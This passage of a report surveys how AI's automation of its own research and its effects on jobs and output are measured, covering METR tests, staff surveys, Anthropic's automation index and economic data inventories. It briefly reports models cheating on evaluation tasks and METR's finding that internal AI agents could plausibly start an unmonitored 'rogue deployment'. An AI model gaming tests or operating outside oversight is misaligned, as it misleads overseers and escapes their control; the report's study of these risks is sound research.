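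Chan and colleagues graded all 14 metrics by feasibility and sensitivity, but did not estimate how much each would improve a forecast. They advise companies that want to track the extent of automation to begin with headcount, the use of computing power and capital's share, which are relatively straightforward.

### The limits of METR's tests

Scores on research tasks are the most widely available of these metrics, but the best models are now too good for many of the tests. Only 5 of the 228 tasks used to estimate METR's time horizon would take a person 16 hours or longer. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying this is at the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks. Estimates beyond that point depend heavily on a few tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve.

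Cheating makes the problem worse. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Going from 11 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, so the choice of scoring rule can shift the estimate by more than 400 days of progress, even at the fastest rate METR has published. METR has since added much longer tasks, which let it measure longer time horizons but don't settle how to score runs in which a model cheats.

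Companies that run out of useful tests have to rely on other evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged how far its models could automate research. METR reviewed that judgement and found that it rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had saturated most of the relevant tests.

### What technical workers report

METR (2026) ran a much larger survey between February and April 2026. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked how AI had changed both the speed and the value of their work. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week. Asked only about speed, they would report a huge gain, even if the chart added little to the project.

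The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 (in retrospect), 2 times for March 2026, and 2.5 times for March 2027 (a forecast).

There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about an earlier METR experiment in which people overestimated the time AI saved them by an average of 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

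Experiments should give better answers, but they have become harder to run. In an update on its study of software developers, METR (2026) reported that some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others struggled to report how long a task took because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of seven staff members' use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but the researcher thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower, because doing some tasks ten times as fast doesn't necessarily create ten times as much value.

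For AI companies, METR recommends asking about value rather than speed, and surveying managers or people who study productivity, because they may give less biased answers than those doing the work. METR would also like to repeat its survey inside the major AI companies. Forecasters of AI progress need to know how much AI speeds up research inside those companies, so this would help them more than another survey of technical workers in general.

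### Figures from inside the companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared private information, such as how they used the models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without people's knowledge. This finding concerns oversight rather than the speed of research, but the access shows that four competing companies were willing to let the same outside group examine them.

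In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing its own measure of automation, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no humans are involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

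Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. If a newer model gave the same work higher ratings, the index would rise without any change in what Claude did. People could check for this by rating a random sample themselves, and by having the same model rate both the February and August records.

The index also doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up research. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none, while other tasks take as long as before. Research would then be 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times as fast. If all work at AL3 or above used to take 90% of their time and now took none, research would be ten times as fast. The published percentages are consistent with any speed-up in that range, and with none if supervising and correcting Claude takes up the time saved.

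In November, METR's study of Anthropic gave a more direct estimate. Using Anthropic's index of benchmark results, METR found that models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI's use in research, though with a lot of uncertainty, and found that growth in computing power did not explain the speedup.

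Some Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If they are even roughly right, most of the gain is lost between an individual's work and the finished model. Time spent on less valuable tasks or a shortage of computing power for experiments might explain the loss. METR also warned that its estimate could be too high, because the benchmark tasks are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

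### The numbers that would change the forecast

Cunningham and colleagues went further than proposing metrics. They put each missing quantity into a formula and listed what companies would have to publish to estimate it. The acceleration sustains itself if:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capabilities on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capabilities) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines people, experiments and AI labour. Both seem to grow about threefold a year, so the return is about 1. The economists measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They estimated the third term at 6.5 from the link between that score and computing power. The second term would therefore have to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about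 15%, which means that a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9%, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. This suggests the feedback is too weak for now but getting stronger. The paper calls the calculation "back-of-the-envelope", and in a July note (METR, 2026) the paper's METR authors describe it as a very loose first draft.

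The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The threefold figure comes from one study of *pretraining*, the first and usually longest stage of training a language model. The paper's two other estimates, which cover the whole process of building a model, are 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. With 3.5-fold improvement and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to 13%. With tenfold improvement, it falls to about 7%, and an actual figure of 9% would mean that the self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. Outsiders can't easily choose between these estimates, because companies have published little about the computing power used to train models since 2024.

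Researchers could test the 9% estimate if they knew another missing number, the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems to do research. The economists show that, if companies divide their spending efficiently, the effect of AI capabilities on research effort equals this share multiplied by γ. They put γ, the value of a more capable AI researcher relative to more copies of it, at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. For the effect to be 9%, the share would have to be between 30% and 60%, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on people and experiments. If the share were 10%, the effect would be only 1.5% to 3%.

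The two methods' estimates therefore seem to differ by a factor of three or more. Engineers may be overstating how much AI helps, γ may be too low, or companies may already spend far more on AI labour than outsiders think. The paper's table of existing evidence lists "No data available" for this spending share. Knowing the share at even one company would rule out some of these explanations, so it is one of the most informative numbers on the list. Chan and colleagues' breakdown of computing power would supply much of what is needed.

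OpenAI has published something close to this missing data. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But it did not give the starting share, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

The economists also want to know how easily AI labour can replace experiments. The ideal study would randomly vary research teams' staff and computing power, but it would be very expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, a large supply of AI researchers might not help much either.

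Forecasters of jobs and output need further data because AI could speed up its own research without improving equally at other work. Algorithms are relatively easy to test, so AI might become very good at improving them while progressing more slowly on work that is hard to check. The speed-up might also be short-lived. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing needed to train a model, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls by only about half, and further improvements to that process hardly reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which kinds of algorithm benefit most from AI's help, which would show whether gains are concentrated in this way.

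### Why companies withhold data, and proposals for disclosure

In 2024, many leading companies stopped publishing how much computing power they used in pretraining. Chan and colleagues explain that a breakdown of computing power would show competitors how much a company has and how productively the company uses it. Other metrics could reveal research strategies, expose security weaknesses or make a company's products look unsafe. Companies might also understate how much they have automated if they fear government intervention.

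Anthropic redacted details from METR's November report because they were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers by giving them a "roadmap", according to co-founder Sam McCandlish, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish also said that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

The roadmap argument is stronger for some data than for others. A description of which research tasks AI does best could help a competitor directly. The percentage of research spending that goes on AI labour seems less likely to help anyone build a better model, though it might still encourage competitors to spend more.

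Chan and colleagues propose that companies give the most sensitive figures to governments or auditors in confidence, and that governments might publish only industry totals. A total hides less when there are few companies. If three report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the sum of the other two. The government could publish a range instead, and forecasters could still see whether AI labour takes up 5% or 50% of spending.

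For data that companies collect themselves, the paper suggests outside checks and standard methods. For instance, a company could pay an independent group to run its staff survey, so that the questions are the same at every company. Outsiders can also estimate headcount and computing power from public sources, though in less detail.

No company appears to have published the full set of metrics, but several have released parts of it. The table shows the figures that were public in early November 2026.

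| Metric | Published figures | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | Results in reports on new models; OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks | Results from several companies on the same realistic tasks |
| Staff surveys | Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Value as well as speed; safety teams compared with others |
| Researchers' time | At Anthropic, setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% of interactive AI sessions | The share of researchers' whole working time |
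| Headcount | A fall from 27% to 9% in Anthropic's junior technical hiring | Number of researchers by team and seniority |
| Use of computing power | About 6% of Anthropic's research computing went on safety in one July week; OpenAI's 100-fold rise | Shares for training, experiments and AI labour |
| Capital's share of research spending | Apparently none | The percentage, and how it changes |

The figures on hiring and supervision come from an Anthropic study released in October and described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* AI agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, so people's attention may be limiting the pace of work at Anthropic. If Anthropic kept publishing this figure, forecasters could use it, since a steady fall would suggest that AI agents needed people less.

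Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to keep publishing its measurements and to bring in outside evaluators. It has also urged other developers to publish similar figures, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. Chan and colleagues' list may have encouraged this, but there is little evidence that it did. In May 2026, two months after the list came out, Anthropic promised more detailed information on how AI had sped up its work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But the index it later released was not one of the list's 14 metrics.

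## Inventories of data on AI, jobs and output

Economists who forecast AI's effects on jobs and output have far more public data than forecasters of AI research do, but it comes from dozens of surveys, payroll files and usage logs that measure different things. In ARI's *Letter Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (September 2025), economists asked the US government for "granular and timely" data. To act on such a request, an agency first has to know which data already exist. An inventory can help by listing the existing sources, what each one measures, for whom and how often, and what none of them covers.

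### The GovAI catalogue

In 2026, Aguirre and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) compiled one of the broadest inventories. They sort the evidence into seven categories. On their site, they describe the inventory as a work in progress that may contain errors.

| Kind of source | Example | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption surveys | The US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of firms | Most use their own categories instead of standard job codes |
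| AI companies' usage data | Anthropic's analysis of millions of conversations with Claude | Each covers one company's users |
| Exposure measures | Ratings of which tasks a language model could help with | They don't show whether anyone uses AI for those tasks |
| Benchmarks | OpenAI's GDPval, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | A good score doesn't show that a firm could use the model profitably |
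| Experiments | Trials in customer support, consulting and coding | Results may not apply to other jobs |
| Labour market data | Household surveys and payroll records | They don't record who uses AI |
| Proxies | Job advertisements, patents and web searches | They measure AI use only indirectly |

The catalogue lists six main gaps. Three are relevant to the dispute over entry-level jobs: no survey tracks AI use by occupation over time, hardly anyone has checked exposure predictions against later employment, and researchers rarely link firms' use of AI to what happens to their workers.

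Displacement is also hard to observe. People who lose their jobs drop out of surveys of employers, and a firm can shrink without dismissing anyone. SIEPR, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, a tenth of them leave each year, and it replaces only half of them because AI does some of the work. After a year it has 950 employees and has made no layoffs. Figures on hiring would show a fall, but they would look the same if the firm had lost customers.

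Another gap is that detailed data on what people do with AI come from only a few companies, which have different users and classify conversations differently. Aguirre asks AI companies to publish such data regularly, explain how they classify conversations and state what share of all use they analysed. The sixth gap is that most of the good data come from the United States.

Even the existing usage data are easy to misreport. According to Aguirre, an OpenAI study found that most ChatGPT use is unrelated to work. Goldschlag writes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a review for the policy research organisation Economic Innovation Group, that the same study found work-related messages growing from 53% to more than 70% of the total. The two accounts can't both be right, and Goldschlag appears to have swapped work-related and other messages.

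### Frequency and detail

Aguirre and Manning propose adding a pair of questions to the monthly Current Population Survey: "In the past month, did you use AI tools for work tasks?" and "Has AI use changed your job responsibilities?" A yearly supplement could cover which activities people use AI for, whether it makes them more productive and what they spend on subscriptions. Federal surveys set a precedent by adding questions about personal computers and the internet when those were new.

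Their preference for frequent questions over detailed ones makes sense for the national trend but less so for single occupations, where the catalogue found the gap. Suppose 60,000 workers answer each month, and half of the people in some occupation use AI. If 1% of workers have that occupation, the sample includes about 600 of them, and the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points. If 0.1% do, the sample includes about 60, and the margin is 13 points. A statistician would have to combine many months of answers to get a useful estimate for the smaller occupation. Goldschlag similarly considers existing data from the survey unsuitable for studying groups as small as programmers aged 22 to 25.

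The question about responsibilities also needs a starting date. Someone whose duties changed in 2024 could truthfully answer yes every month from then on, so the total would not show whether change was speeding up. Neither question would reveal much about displacement, because people who lose their jobs often don't know whether AI was the reason.

### Three reviews of American data

Three reviews from the summer of 2026 focus on American sources. Goldschlag's June review lists the strengths and weaknesses of federal statistics, outside surveys and private data. In a July note by Federal Reserve staff, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) collect public indicators in the order in which they expect AI's effects to appear. In an August brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial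 intelligence*, Beech (2026) starts from policymakers' questions about unemployment, pay, job openings and adoption.

| Review | Gaps it stresses | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Goldschlag | Irregular questions on AI, no occupations in the largest job records, firms' AI use not linked to jobs | Eleven changes to existing surveys and records |
| Soto and colleagues | The cost of adapting a business to AI, the prices firms pay for it, how heavily they use it, its share of GDP | A data file of indicators to follow |
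| Beech | Yes-or-no questions on adoption, sources that cannot be joined, little data on contractors or on jobs that firms leave unfilled | A map of federal sources, with recommendations to come |

Goldschlag, Beech and Aguirre all call for linking data on which firms use AI to data on their workers. Beech points out that the Census Bureau already holds both kinds. It runs the two main surveys of firms that cover AI, and it keeps the records that connect workers to their employers over time. No other agency would have to share data, so this looks like one of the easier gaps to close. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Goldschlag thanks Manning for comments on his paper and all three inventories cover many of the same surveys.

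Linked data would not show what caused a change in employment either. According to Goldschlag, firms that use AI tend to be large or young, and they are more productive and pay higher wages. Such firms might have hired differently from others even without AI. Researchers would need to compare each firm before and after it adopted AI, which requires data on when the firm adopted it as well as whether it did.

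Goldschlag's most ambitious proposal is to add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which count jobs, hires and departures by industry and place. The Census Bureau produces these counts by combining states' unemployment insurance records, in which employers report the wages of millions of people but not their occupations. Goldschlag suggests that the bureau could match the occupations people write on their tax returns to their job records, or that states could require employers to report occupations, as Washington State has begun to do.

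He argues that this would provide data quickly enough to make partnerships with private payroll companies unnecessary, but he estimates that the indicators come out about nine months late. Beech puts the lag in the underlying data at four to six months. In late June, Fortune (2026) described a dashboard based on private payroll records that already included April. Goldschlag's plan to add the National Directory of New Hires, to which employers must report within 20 days, would speed up the hiring figures, but until that happens, forecasters who want recent numbers still need the payroll companies.

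Unemployment insurance records also leave out independent contractors, who Beech says make up a growing share of workers. There is some evidence that AI is replacing them. Goldschlag cites a study of spending by customers of Ramp, an expense management company. It found that firms that relied on online freelance marketplaces spent less there as they spent more on AI. If this is common, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators would still leave out some of the people AI affects first, even with occupations added.

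The Federal Reserve note is the only one of the four inventories to discuss the costs of AI at length. To replace a whole process with AI, a firm has to connect the AI to its own systems, and Soto and colleagues write that nobody can directly observe the cost of doing so. The price of using a model is easier to see but hard to interpret. Suppose one model costs $2 per million tokens and needs a million tokens for a task, while a better model costs $6 per million and needs only 200,000. The better model costs three times as much per token, but the task costs $1.20 instead of $2. Large customers may also negotiate private discounts. Soto and colleagues therefore did not publish a series for token prices, although they think the price of AI could become the main limit on adoption.

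They also had to estimate how much building AI infrastructure adds to GDP, because the national accounts don't report it separately. They added up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computer equipment. Without the subtraction, a firm's $10 billion purchase of imported servers would count as an addition to GDP, when it raises investment and imports by the same amount and adds nothing directly. But each category includes spending unrelated to AI. Company accounts also combine AI with other spending. At Amazon, which spends the most on capital among the big technology firms, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of property and equipment at the end of 2025.

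These authors mostly want to add to existing systems, and Goldschlag says the statistical infrastructure is already in place. But Lane, in *America's Workforce Desperately Needs a Data Overhaul*, calls the system archaic and expensive, and wants a National Center for Data and Evidence to supplement it.

### Why adoption figures disagree

Goldschlag found that estimates of the share of American firms using AI in 2025 ranged from 9% to 78%. Estimates of how many workers use it also differ.

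| Source | Who counts as using AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annual Business Survey, 2023 | Firms, asked about 2020 to 2022 | About 6% |
| Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, old wording | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | About 10% in September 2025 |
| The same survey, new wording | Firms using AI in any business function | About 17% in November 2025, 18% in February 2026 |
| Ramp | Its business customers that pay for AI services | 48% in February 2026 |
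| Survey of senior executives (Yotzov and others) | Firms using at least one AI-related technology | 78% |
| Gallup | Workers using AI at work | 19% in 2025 |
| Pew Research | Workers using AI at work | 21% in 2025 |
| Academic survey (Hartley and others) | Workers using AI at work | 36% in December 2025 |

Definitions account for much of the spread. The executives' survey included robotics and autonomous vehicles, and only 54% of firms in it used language models to generate text. The results also depend on who answers. A finance director may know about every AI system a firm has bought, while a junior employee filling in a government form may not. Goldschlag notes that researchers disagree about how much difference this makes. Ramp's figure comes from payments, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or definition of AI. However, Ramp's customers are not typical American firms, and its data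 would miss the use of free chatbots.

Surveys of firms and surveys of workers can give different rates of AI adoption even if every answer is accurate. For example, an economy might have ten large firms with 110 workers each and ninety small firms with 10 each, for a total of 2,000 workers. If five large firms and five small ones have adopted AI, a survey of firms finds 10% adoption. Weighting the same answers by employment gives 30%, because those ten firms employ 600 people. If half of those 600 use AI, and a tenth of the other 1,400 workers use a chatbot they signed up for on their own, a survey of workers finds 22%. A forecaster who compared the 10% with the 22% might mistakenly conclude that one survey was wrong.

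Changes in a survey's wording can also make adoption appear to jump. In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its fortnightly question about AI use from producing goods and services to any business function, and the reported adoption rate rose from 10% to 17%. Under the old wording, the rate had taken roughly two years to rise from about 4% to 10%, so anyone who joined the two series would see about two years of growth, at the earlier pace, in a few weeks. The new question is probably better, since many firms use AI for marketing or accounts. The bureau could have kept the two series comparable by asking a random half of firms the old question for a few months.

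The Census Bureau sends each round of the fortnightly survey to about 200,000 firms, but only 10 to 15% reply. Those 20,000 to 30,000 responses are plenty for a national figure but too few for small industries or states. The bureau also withholds about 28% of the state-level figures to protect confidentiality.

Two British surveys look more consistent, but their totals may agree partly by chance. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) compares a 2023 survey, in which 20% of firms were using or testing AI, with a 2024 survey, in which 19% were. In the 2023 survey, 60% of firms said that AI was not applicable to them, against 51% in the 2024 survey. Among the remaining firms, the shares using or testing AI were 50% and 39%. The surveys were also a year apart, and adoption was probably rising.

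Even an accurate adoption rate is a poor guide to output, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or AI handles all its customer service. Data on time saved are more useful. A late-2024 survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 27% of American workers had used generative AI at work in the past week, and that it saved time equal to 1.4% of work hours. If that is an average over all workers, users saved about 5% of their hours on average, or two hours in a 40-hour week. If those users came to save four hours, the total time saved would double without any new users. Forecasters of output therefore need data on hours saved as well as the number of users.

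In the fortnightly survey, more than 95% of firms reported that AI had not changed their number of employees, and those that did report a change were split about evenly between increases and decreases. Firms' own judgements of AI's effects are not conclusive, and Goldschlag expects them to become less reliable. The longer a firm has used AI, the more other changes it will have made in that time, and the harder it will be to tell whether AI or something else affected its hiring.

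### From exposure to employment

Because data on actual use are poor, most studies of AI and jobs rely on exposure measures. The best-known comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a paper that OpenAI published in 2023. The researchers had people and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judge which of the tasks listed in O\*NET a language model could help with, then added up the results for each occupation. According to The Argument, an online magazine, the headline finding was that 80% of jobs could have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed.

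Other researchers have matched the text of patents to job tasks, or linked AI's progress in areas such as translation to the abilities that each job requires. Beech reports that O\*NET, the source of the underlying job descriptions, averages only 71 observations per occupation and that some of its data date from 2006. It may therefore omit tasks that people took up recently, such as checking an AI system's work.

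To study employment, economists combine exposure scores with surveys or payroll records and compare exposed workers with others. Some studies that use the Current Population Survey find little difference, while others find that exposed workers have higher unemployment and shorter hours. In the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, exposed workers aged 22 to 25 show a 16% relative decline in employment, even after allowing for shocks to their firms. According to Fortune, the gap has since grown by about half a percentage point a month, and it remained when Brynjolfsson excluded the technology sector or allowed for remote work. But Goldschlag cites a study by Lambert and Schindler in which work-from-home policies predicted the fall in early-career hiring better than AI did.

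Researchers have a similar dispute over output. Soto and colleagues grouped American industries into three levels of exposure to AI. Productivity seems to have grown faster in the most exposed industries, but the trends at all three levels have been fairly steady, so Soto and colleagues saw no clear effect of AI. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity* that a large upward revision to the national figures did show signs of gains from AI. Testing this would require data on which industries use AI heavily, because exposed industries such as finance and information may have had different trends from the others long before language models.

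Researchers can partly test exposure measures without new data. Aguirre suggests checking whether workers in the most exposed occupations report using AI the most, and whether AI companies' usage data show the same pattern. There would be little reason to predict job losses with a measure that failed both tests. Passing them would still not show whether AI was helping those workers or replacing them.

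### Lists that start from theory

An economist can also begin with a theory of how AI might change the economy, and ask what data would test it. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) defined transformative AI as systems that could change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but much faster. They named nine "Grand Challenges". Four are familiar topics in economics: growth, innovation, income distribution, and how an economy gets through a transition. The others are decision-making power, economic relations between countries, the flow of information, AI safety and people's well-being.

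Topics such as "decision-making power" are headings for open questions, since no statistical office could collect data on them as they stand. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, also poses 16 questions and proposes seven groups of indicators. Some of the indicators, such as computing power and productivity, also appear in the inventories. Less obvious ones include long-term interest rates, which may change when investors come to expect faster growth. Interest rates might therefore give an early sign, whereas employment figures show what has already happened. But interest rates also respond to inflation and government borrowing, so they would be weak evidence on their own.

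The draft also points out a problem with a popular definition of transformative AI as the point when AI can do some large share of human tasks. People have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks they did in 1800 and have found new ones since. Researchers measuring automation therefore have to specify which year's tasks they count.

Coyle and Poquiz used a narrower theory, the system of national accounts from which statisticians calculate GDP. They follow AI from its inputs, such as chips, energy and data, to its effects on firms and households, and ask at each step what the accounts would miss. Their chapter is in Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a volume of sixteen studies with the same title as the draft.

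National accounts record what people pay for AI but not what free users gain from it. Coyle and Poquiz estimate that ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers and 400 million weekly users, so only about 4% of users were paying. Data on firms' use of AI are also limited, because most surveys ask only whether a firm uses AI, and agencies usually combine purchases of AI with other software. According to Goldschlag, the 2025 round of an annual US Census Bureau survey is due to ask firms how much they spend on AI. But in mid-2026 the bureau had published only the survey's 2023 results, so the answers will probably not appear before the second half of 2027.

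Spending figures would still not show how firms reorganise their work. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to the steam engine. Tables of what industries bought and sold would have shown the cotton industry buying more steam engines and selling more cotton, but not the move from home workshops to factories. Tracking that move would have required counts of factories and urban textile workers. Similarly, a newspaper might use AI to write routine articles and keep a few editors to check them. The editors' job title would stay the same while their work changed completely. Coyle and Poquiz suggest surveys of how people spend their time at work and studies of firms' workflows.

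AI could even make output appear to fall. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 to draft a contract, and an AI service then does it equally well for $100. If statisticians treat the two as the same service, they record a 90% fall in price and no change in real output. If they treat the AI service as a new and unrelated product, they record a 90% fall in output, although the client has the same contract and $900 more. The sales data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how statisticians measure price and quality.

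Of the two theory-based lists, Coyle and Poquiz's is much more useful to a statistical office. They separate familiar problems that AI makes worse, such as measuring the quality of services, from new ones, such as valuing the work of AI agents, and suggest indicators for each. An office could turn several of these indicators into survey questions within a year or two. The nine challenges would take much more work, but they include matters that no national accounts cover, such as political power and the spread of false information.

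### One missing number

The *price elasticity of demand* is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when a price falls by 1%. It can determine whether AI creates or destroys jobs in an industry, yet none of the four inventories lists it as a gap.

Suppose AI raises workers' productivity by 25%, labour is a firm's only cost, and competition forces the firm to pass on all its savings. Each unit now takes 1 / 1.25, or 80%, as much labour as before, so the price falls by 20%. If the elasticity, ε, is constant, sales are multiplied by 0.8 to the power of −ε. The firm needs 1.25 times fewer workers for a given volume of sales, so:

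jobs after / jobs before = 0.8^(−ε) / 1.25 = 1.25^(ε − 1)

The table also shows that if labour is only half of the cost and other costs per unit stay the same, the price falls by 10%.

| Elasticity | Sales, if labour is the only cost | Jobs, if labour is the only cost | Jobs, if labour is half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% | −16% |
| 1 | +25% | No change | −11% |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% | −6% |

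To predict whether a productivity gain will raise or lower employment, a forecaster needs to know the elasticity of demand, labour's share of costs and how much of the savings reach customers, as well as the size of the gain. In the simple case, jobs grow if the elasticity is above 1. If labour is half the cost, the elasticity has to be above about 2.1. If the firm faces no competition and keeps its price unchanged, a fifth of the jobs disappear whatever the elasticity.

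If the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the forecast for the simple case ranges from an 11% loss of jobs to a 12% gain. A study that established the elasticity to within 0.1 would make the forecast accurate to within about 2 percentage points.

To estimate the elasticity, researchers need cases in which the price changed for a reason unrelated to demand, such as one group of accounting firms adopting AI before another. Records of prices and sales alone can mislead, because a rise in demand can push up both and make it look as if higher prices increase sales. Researchers also need to know what customers paid. Economists already build price indices from supermarket scanner data and prices collected from websites, but legal and consulting fees are often private, and the quality of the service changes along with the price. Coyle and Poquiz found the same problems in the national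 accounts.

Some researchers have tried to infer the elasticity of demand for human work from employment. *The Bottom Rung*, a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that this demand must be elastic if firms employ more people in work that AI makes more productive. This may well be true, but other things, such as general economic growth, could also have raised employment. A forecaster can't safely use past employment to estimate the elasticity and then treat the resulting forecast as independent evidence about jobs.

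The draft agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues came closer to including the elasticity of demand. Its indicators include how easily AI can replace labour in different jobs, and how readily consumers switch between the resulting products. The inventories may have left elasticity out because their compilers looked at surveys of firms, workers and AI use, none of which even partly measures how customers respond to prices. An economist building even a simple model of employment needs that number from the start.

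### What an inventory can miss

An inventory is good for finding gaps between existing sources. Researchers can easily see, for example, that nothing links a data set on firms to one on workers, or that a survey leaves out an occupation. An agency can often fill such gaps by adding a question or matching two files. It is much harder to find missing data this way if nobody has thought of collecting anything like it.

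In *Predicting AI job exposure*, Evans gives the example of taxis. He worked on mobile technology in the 2000s, when people in the industry talked constantly about location data but did not think of it as a threat to taxi drivers. At most, they might have expected better dispatching. Uber then changed the nature of the job and made some million-dollar taxi licences worthless. A smartphone exposure score from 2005 would probably not have reflected this, because smartphones affected taxi drivers by letting other people compete for their passengers, not by doing the driving.

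An inventory of taxi data from the same year might have noted that cities published fares and licence numbers but not drivers' hours. Data on hours would have slightly improved forecasts of drivers' incomes. It would have been more useful to know how many people with cars would give lifts to strangers for money, but an economist would have had to imagine the business before asking.

Evans thinks something similar could happen with AI. A company may employ some people whose work AI can't match, but be safe from competitors partly because it also employs many people to do dull work that would be expensive to copy. If AI makes the dull work cheap, new competitors can enter, and the skilled employees may lose their jobs even though their tasks have low exposure to AI. To forecast this, an economist would need data on what protects companies from competition, which none of the four inventories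 mentions.

Theory can find some of these gaps, but economists can only model mechanisms that someone has thought of. Another approach is to look for changes before deciding what to count. Goldschlag recommends regular AI supplements to the fortnightly survey, partly to leave room for questions that nobody has considered yet. He also wants the Census Bureau to publish counts of new AI businesses, because he expects the most radical changes in how people work to appear in companies designed around AI. Each year, the bureau could ask a sample of these businesses' founders an open question about what they do differently from older competitors.

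## Open letters, a ranking workshop and the official response

Statistical offices need money and a reason to collect the data they know are missing, so some economists and policy groups have made their requests directly to governments. In September 2025, American economists wrote to the US Labor Secretary. In June 2026, two policy institutes held a workshop in Brussels to rank indicators, and in July economists published a statement called "We Must Act Now".

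### The letter to the Labor Secretary

Forty-two economists and policy experts signed the *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer* (2025), organised by the nonprofit advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The signatories included four Nobel laureates and two former chairs of the Federal Reserve (MacKenzie, *Economists to DOL*). They disagreed about how AI would affect jobs and what the government should do about it, but they all wanted better data.

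Several signatories also worked on other lists. Brynjolfsson had co-chaired both National Academies committees, and Manning later helped compile the GovAI inventory. The signatories cited the second National Academies report in support of their request, so one list clearly influenced another, though partly through people who worked on both.

The economists' most specific requests concerned the Current Population Survey. Its sample last grew in 2001, from 50,000 to 60,000 households, and its response rate has fallen considerably in the past decade. They asked the department to reverse that fall, enlarge the sample and add a supplement on AI, with questions about entry-level work and training.

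They were especially concerned about entry-level jobs, where a small sample is a serious problem. Suppose the survey reaches 600 workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations each month. If the samples are independent, chance alone could change that number by about 11% from one month to the same month a year later (the 95% margin of error). Doubling the sample would cut the margin to 8%.

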